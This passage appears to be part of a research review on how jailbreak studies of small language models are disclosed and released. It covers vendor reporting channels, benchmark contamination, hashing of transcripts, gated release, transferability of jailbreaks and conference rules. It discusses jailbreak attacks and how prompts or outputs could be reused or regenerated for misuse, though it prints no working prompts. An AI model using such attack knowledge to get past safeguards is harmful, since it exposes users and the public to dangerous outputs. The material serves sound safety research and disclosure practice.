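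A company may still accept reports of problems that its bounty excludes. Piao and colleagues describe Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as active supporters of AI vulnerability reporting, and five of the nine vendors in that group had a dedicated channel for such reports. At least one program focused on universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many requests. Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI problems, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. These terms date from August 2025 or earlier and may well have changed, since the study counted 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025.

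*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes reporting one jailbreak method to three companies.

- Anthropic received a report at its user-safety address in April 2026 and another on 20 May. Neither brought any meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers at the company, one of whom replied and promised to pass on a detailed report.
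- OpenAI received a report through its content form on 20 May. Its support staff replied within days, thanked Rivasseau and forwarded the findings to the responsible teams.
- Google received two reports through the reporting function inside Gemini on 20 May and sent no reply.

These are one person's experiences, and the choice of channel may explain part of the difference. Piao and colleagues mention a dedicated Google program for reports of this kind, which Rivasseau doesn't list among the channels tried. Even so, two of the companies whose written policies looked most supportive were the hardest to reach. An academic who wants to report responsibly shouldn't need to find a sympathetic employee.

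It is also hard to tell whether the reports had any effect. By 5 June, Gemini's harmful answers had become shorter. On 9 June, Anthropic released its first model that doesn't let users switch off its reasoning step, a change Rivasseau had recommended. The paper suggests that the report may have contributed, but says there was already a trend in that direction. Rivasseau is withholding the code until the companies fix the problem.

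Testers of hosted models face a further deterrent, since reporting a jailbreak means admitting to the test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes researchers who worry about losing their accounts because developers' rules don't clearly state when safety testing counts as a violation. The paper notes that researchers who run Llama locally don't have this problem, since nobody can close their account. Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection for researchers in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI problems and 18% of those that don't. They also cite calls for standard reports and for a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Passing reports along matters for small models, because other people often build on a released model and may never hear about a flaw reported to its original developer.

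### Public prompts wear out as tests

Publication can also make the test less reliable. If a developer trains a model on published jailbreak prompts, the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming much safer against others. Researchers call it contamination when test material ends up in training data, whether a developer added it deliberately or an automated crawler collected it.

Suppose two models would give harmful answers to 40% and 20% of fresh jailbreak prompts. Both developers train on 80 of the 100 prompts in a public test, and the models learn to refuse all 80. The models behave as before on the other 20, so their ASRs on the full test are now about 8% and 4%. Both models look safe, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 4. Even if every prompt that breaks the safer model also breaks the other one, the models differ on only four prompts, which is too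 few for the exact McNemar test to detect a difference.

One of the main arguments for release is that developers can train on the prompts, as Chao and colleagues hoped they would, but a developer who does so makes the prompts less useful for measuring its own models. For example, the low success rate that their strings later had on OpenAI's models may show only that OpenAI had blocked those strings.

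If a small open-weight model's file predates a set of prompts, the model can't have been trained on them, so its score on that set remains valid indefinitely. But a newer model could have been trained on those prompts, which would make a comparison between the two misleading. Testing both models on unpublished prompts of the same kind would show whether the newer model's advantage is real.

A private test set avoids contamination, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. Researchers can instead publish a renewable benchmark, because they expect to replace it. JBDistill, a 2025 method for building such benchmarks, runs existing attacks against a few development models to produce a large pool of prompts, then selects a smaller set that works well on those models. When the set becomes too familiar, researchers can repeat the process and publish a new one.

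Replacing the prompts with each edition makes it harder to track progress. If two sets of 100 prompts come from the same source and a model's ASR is near 50%, its scores on the two sets will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a fall of 10 points between editions would be weak evidence of improvement. Rerunning the older models on the new set solves this, which is always possible with downloaded weights but often impossible with hosted models. Prompts that researchers chose because they broke certain models will also tend to make those models look worse than others, so those models shouldn't be ranked with the others.

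### Access on request, and results that nobody can check

Critics of withholding argue that "available on request" often means unavailable. An author may change jobs, ignore the request or refuse without giving a reason. The survey by Lent and colleagues gives this argument some support. They classed 36% of the 80 papers as functionally closed-source, a category that covers papers with no code, broken links or empty code repositories. If promises of public files fail this way, promises to answer requests will probably do no better. Nobody seems to have measured how often requests for jailbreak text succeed.

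Access rules can also exclude the wrong people. Pal and Owiredu-Ashley both did their studies independently, and GPTFuzzer's requirement of an academic address would shut out many researchers like them. It would also admit any student with a university account. A better arrangement would give the files to an institution that publishes its criteria, answers within a fixed time and reports how many requests it refuses. That takes money and staff, which a lone author rarely has.

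The more serious objection is that secrecy can protect weak results. A paper that withholds its prompts and answers can report an impressive ASR made up of empty replies, and readers cannot find out. This can happen without dishonesty, since most of the judge errors described earlier were honest mistakes. Lent and colleagues write that most security researchers reject relying on secrecy in general, because secrets are hard to keep and create a false sense of safety. They suggest that researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should also ask whether to publish the paper.

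Pal's study, which states its limits unusually openly, shows what readers lose when the models' answers are missing. Phi-3.5-mini had an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.4%, well below other small models. But the judge may have counted some confused replies as successes, and subtracting every confused reply lowers Phi's ASR to 16.2%, close to the 15.3% the same correction gives for Llama-3.1-70B. Among the other small models, the correction moves Qwen2.5-0.5B from the highest ASR to the third highest. A reader with the answers could check a sample of the confused replies to see how many were real successes. Without the answers, the only way is to rebuild the test from the public templates and run the models again. For Phi, which decoded greedily, the new answers would probably be close to the originals. The Qwen and Llama models sampled theirs, so a checker would read different replies from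 the ones the judge scored.

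## What each form of release lets an outsider check

A study can release much more than a score without printing every transcript. Pal's labels and counts, for example, let readers redo the statistics but not read the answers. The table lists six levels of release for a test of small open-weight models. It assumes the team always names its models, settings and judge, which carries little risk.

| Release | What an outsider can check | What a misuser gains |
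|---|---|---|
| Overall rates | Margins of error from the choice of prompts | Knowledge of which model is weakest |
| A label for every prompt | The rates themselves, and paired tests between models | Knowledge of which requests each model answers |
| Labels and a hash of every transcript | The same, and later whether the team has changed its transcripts | Nothing more, if the team hashes carefully |
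| Labels, hashes and prompts, with outputs withheld | Whether a rerun gives the same labels, and whether another judge agrees about the new outputs | Working prompts, and outputs for anyone who can run the model |
| Everything, under gated release | All of the above and the labels on the original outputs, but only for approved people | Little, unless a file leaks or the wrong person gets approval |
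| Everything, public | The same, for anyone | Prompts and outputs, with no need to run a model |

A file of labels doesn't need to contain any jailbreak text. If the harmful requests come from a public list such as JailbreakBench's, the file can identify each request by its number on the list and leave out the wording around it.

A team could also publish the model's answers and withhold the prompts. Readers could then relabel the answers but not rerun the test, and someone with harmful intent would get any correct instructions in them.

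### Regenerating withheld outputs

Greedy decoding appeals to testers because its outputs are repeatable. This also means that if a team tests a small open-weight model and withholds only the outputs, anyone can regenerate them from the prompts and settings.

Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't need the same hardware and software, because any harmful answer is enough. Suppose 34 of 100 prompts worked on a model, and a rerun on different hardware changes the labels of four prompts, which is at the high end of the usual range. Even if all four had been successes, 30 prompts would still work.

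In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, the switch of number format changed much of the text. Kadadekar inspected 600 of the changed answers. Most differed only in synonyms or phrasing, and none had switched between refusal and compliance. The sample probably missed a few such cases, since one model's refusal rate fell from 79% to 78% after the same change of format.

Sampling protects the outputs little better than greedy decoding does. Someone intent on misuse can sample again without the original random seeds, and a prompt that works in 40% of samples has a 92% chance of working at least once in five tries.

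If a team publishes the labels next to the prompts, someone who wants to misuse the prompts can also see which 66 to skip. The team could leave the labels out, but readers then couldn't run the paired tests.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing.

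A team can keep its transcripts private and publish their hashes with the paper. If a dispute arises, the team can give the transcripts to an editor, who hashes them again. Matching hashes show that nobody has edited the transcripts since publication. They don't show that the labels are right. They also don't show that the model wrote the answers, because the team could have hashed invented text.

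If the prompts came from a public collection, someone could run the whole collection through the model, hash the results and learn from the matches which prompts the study used. The usual remedy is a salt, a long random string that the team adds to each transcript before hashing and reveals only to the editor. A reviewer can't check a transcript against a salted hash without the salt, so salting suits a study that withholds its prompts. A study that publishes them can use plain hashes.

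With plain hashes, a reviewer can rerun the prompts and compare the hashes of the new answers with the released ones. A match on a long answer is strong evidence that the named model produced it, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it didn't, because changing one character gives an unrelated hash and only 12% to 58% of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' reruns were byte-identical. Many of the matches will probably be short refusals, since a long answer has more tokens at which to diverge. If so, the hashes would be least useful for successful jailbreaks, the answers readers most want to check.

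A separate hash of each answer's opening would help, because the opening often shows whether the model refused. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the answers eventually diverged, but a hash of the first 100 tokens would have matched every time. If the openings also differ, the reviewer can still compare labels.

### An invented study of four models

Suppose a team tests four small models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, on the same 100 jailbreak prompts with greedy decoding. The attack success rates are 61%, 34%, 22% and 8%. The team claims that Birch is more vulnerable than Cedar, that others can reproduce the scores, and that the successful answers give real help.

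If the team releases only the overall rates, a reviewer can't run a paired test on Birch and Cedar, because the same two rates can give very different results depending on how many prompts broke both models. If every prompt that broke Cedar also broke Birch, the discordant prompts split 12 to 0, and the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.0005. If no prompt broke both, they split 34 to 22, and *p* is about 0.14.

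A label for every prompt settles this. Say 17 prompts broke only Birch and 5 broke only Cedar. Then

$$p = \frac{2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{22}{i}}{2^{22}} = \frac{2 \times 35443}{4194304} \approx 0.017$$

That is below 0.05, but four models make six pairs. If the team picked this pair after seeing the results, a cautious threshold would be 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The reviewer can now see that the claim does not meet that threshold.

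Hashes become useful only after publication, if the team corrects some labels and a critic suspects that it rewrote the answers too.

If the team also releases the prompts, the reviewer can rerun Birch and Cedar on another card. Suppose four of Birch's labels and one of Cedar's change, giving scores of 36% and 21%. The reviewer then reads the regenerated answers and finds that 15 of Birch's 36 successes only repeat the request, compared with 2 of Cedar's 21. That leaves 21 real successes for Birch and 19 for Cedar. The rerun supports the claim that others can repeat the published scores, but little evidence remains that Birch is more vulnerable.

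Under gated or public release, the reviewer could have read the original answers without running anything and confirmed that the judge made the same mistakes on them. Access to the originals adds fairly little when a greedy rerun gives nearly the same text. Under gated release, other readers would have to trust the reviewer's account.

| Claim | Least release that lets a reviewer check it |
|---|---|
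| The judge's labels favour Cedar over Birch by more than chance | A label for every prompt |
| The transcripts are the same as on publication day | Hashes, once the team shows someone the transcripts |
| Another machine gives about the same scores | Prompts |
| The successful answers give real help | Prompts for regenerated answers, gated or public release for the originals |
| The team tried no other set of prompts | None |

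For greedy tests of open-weight models, releasing the prompts therefore provides most of the value for checking and creates most of the risk of misuse. Releasing the outputs as well usually adds less to both, except when the outputs include correct answers on severe topics.

### Exact text or a description of the method

Withholding prompts achieves less if others can easily rebuild a method from its description. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports rebuilding 30 published methods, eight of them using only the text of the original papers. On average, the success rates came within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, and the 30 methods may have been easier to rebuild than most.

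Even so, the result suggests that withholding the text does little to stop a skilled attacker when the paper fully describes the method. It also weakens the claim that defenders need the original prompts, since they can rebuild the method too.

Reviewers lose more than either group when the exact text is withheld. Rebuilding the method can confirm an average success rate, but it produces new prompts, so it can't show whether the judge mislabelled the original answers or whether a particular prompt worked. The exact text therefore helps reviewers check the study more than it helps a skilled person attack a model.

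None of this applies when the discovery is a prompt's wording. A full description of a short hand-written prompt nearly reveals the prompt, so a team that wants to withhold the prompt also has to keep the description vague.

### Who can act on a warning

The people who can respond to a jailbreak finding need different amounts of detail. Users deciding whether to switch models need only a rough idea of the risk. A company that hosts a model needs prompts to test its attack filter, and a developer training the next version also needs the prompts. Both could get them through gated release, and none of these groups needs the outputs to be public.

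If users can put a safeguard in front of a downloaded model, the objection that nobody can fix it is weaker. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that needs no change to the protected model. A very small model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, drafts 20 answers to each incoming prompt. A safety classifier reads the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags more than 15% of them. Compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, the safeguard cut the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4%, and it let 98% of harmless prompts through. One version cut misses by 57% for one kind of attack but by less than 8% for another.

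Cai and colleagues protected models of 14 to 72 billion parameters with a classifier of 8 billion, which is a small addition for models of that size. Someone who runs a 3-billion-parameter model on one graphics card would need a classifier almost three times as large as the model. For many owners of small models, switching to another model is still more practical.

### How far jailbreaks transfer

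The harm from publishing a small model's jailbreak prompts depends partly on how many other models they work on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, and a judge rated every answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

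For each pair of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's average rating on one model predicted its success on the other. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its ten answers reached 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model had a higher average rating on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 means the ratings predict success no better than chance.

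The predictions were better for pairs of models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways internally. High similarity can be a warning sign of transfer, since no highly similar pair had weak transfer. But some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity does not rule it out.

The relationship was tighter among the six of the 20 models with at least 14 billion parameters, but those six make only 15 pairs, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Similarity is a rougher guide among small models. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions within each pair, so their results can't show whether jailbreaks pass from small models to large ones as easily as from large to small. The AUROC measures how well the predictions rank prompts, so it can be high even if few prompts succeed on the second model.

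Cai and colleagues measured transfer in one direction, from their three larger models to six models with at most 1 billion parameters. The rates varied widely with the models and the attack. Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to give unsafe answers, but many jailbreak prompts did at least some of the time. Drawing up to 35 answers per prompt hardly raised the transfer rate, as expected, because they define the rate as an average over answers, not the chance of at least one harmful answer.

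Neither study isolates transfer from small models to larger, more able ones, which matters most for releasing small-model prompts. Such transfer can vary widely: Chao and colleagues' strings carried over from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 far better than to GPT-4. A team can get better evidence about its own prompts by trying them on a few other models before it decides what to release. In the invented study, the file of labels would already show how many prompts jailbroke all four models.

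### What conferences ask of authors who withhold

USENIX, an association for computing research, requires every submission to its 2027 Security Symposium to include an "Open Science" appendix, according to the preliminary call for papers. The appendix must describe the study's artifacts and how to get them, or explain why the authors can't provide them. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish artifacts, but still asks authors to share them with the reviewers if at all possible and to say which ones will stay private. Only the assigned reviewers may see the private artifacts, and only to evaluate the paper. Readers of the published paper have to trust the reviewers' judgment of those artifacts, although published hashes would at least help establish which files the reviewers saw.

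The 2026 wording was narrower. USENIX's example of a valid reason for withholding artifacts was the need to keep attack methods from misuse "before defenses are deployed". That suits a flaw that a vendor will soon patch, but defenses may never be deployed on copies of a small model that people have already downloaded, so the broader 2027 wording better fits studies of small models. According to the 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX rejects papers that withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason, and authors with a good reason for withholding one part must still share the rest. A team that withholds its jailbreak prompts would presumably still have to release its code.

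A separate ethics appendix was required in 2026 but is only "strongly encouraged" for 2027. Reviewers still assess ethics and may reject a paper on ethical grounds.

Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. The code gives little guidance when the owner has no such procedure, as with many of the vendors that Piao and colleagues examined. Under the code, authors should also provide enough information to reproduce their results, and those who create a new dataset should describe any restrictions on access and justify departures from the conference's recommended data practices.

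NeurIPS has stricter rules for its evaluations and datasets track, where a jailbreak benchmark would normally go. The track's call from NeurIPS (2026) requires that reviewers can open the data and code without a personal request to the authors, and that accepted papers have both public by the deadline for the final version. The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) list gated access as a feature of data platforms, but also state that a paper may lose its place in the proceedings if its dataset isn't public in time. They don't explain whether a gated dataset counts as public, so authors who plan to gate their prompts would benefit from asking the organisers before submitting.

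ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences in computational linguistics, uses a checklist that asks authors to discuss risks, including adversarial attacks and misuse. It mentions gated release and publishing a defence alongside an attack as ways to reduce them. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection, but papers that systematically leave out the reasons face rejection without review. The checklist also asks whether a result comes from a single run, an average or a maximum, which would prevent some of the confusion between greedy and many-attempt scores.

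The same conferences differ on whether they accept papers reporting these checks. USENIX invited replication studies for 2026 but does not accept them for 2027. The NeurIPS track on evaluations welcomes reproductions and audits of earlier tests, so a reviewer who reran Birch and Cedar could submit the result there.
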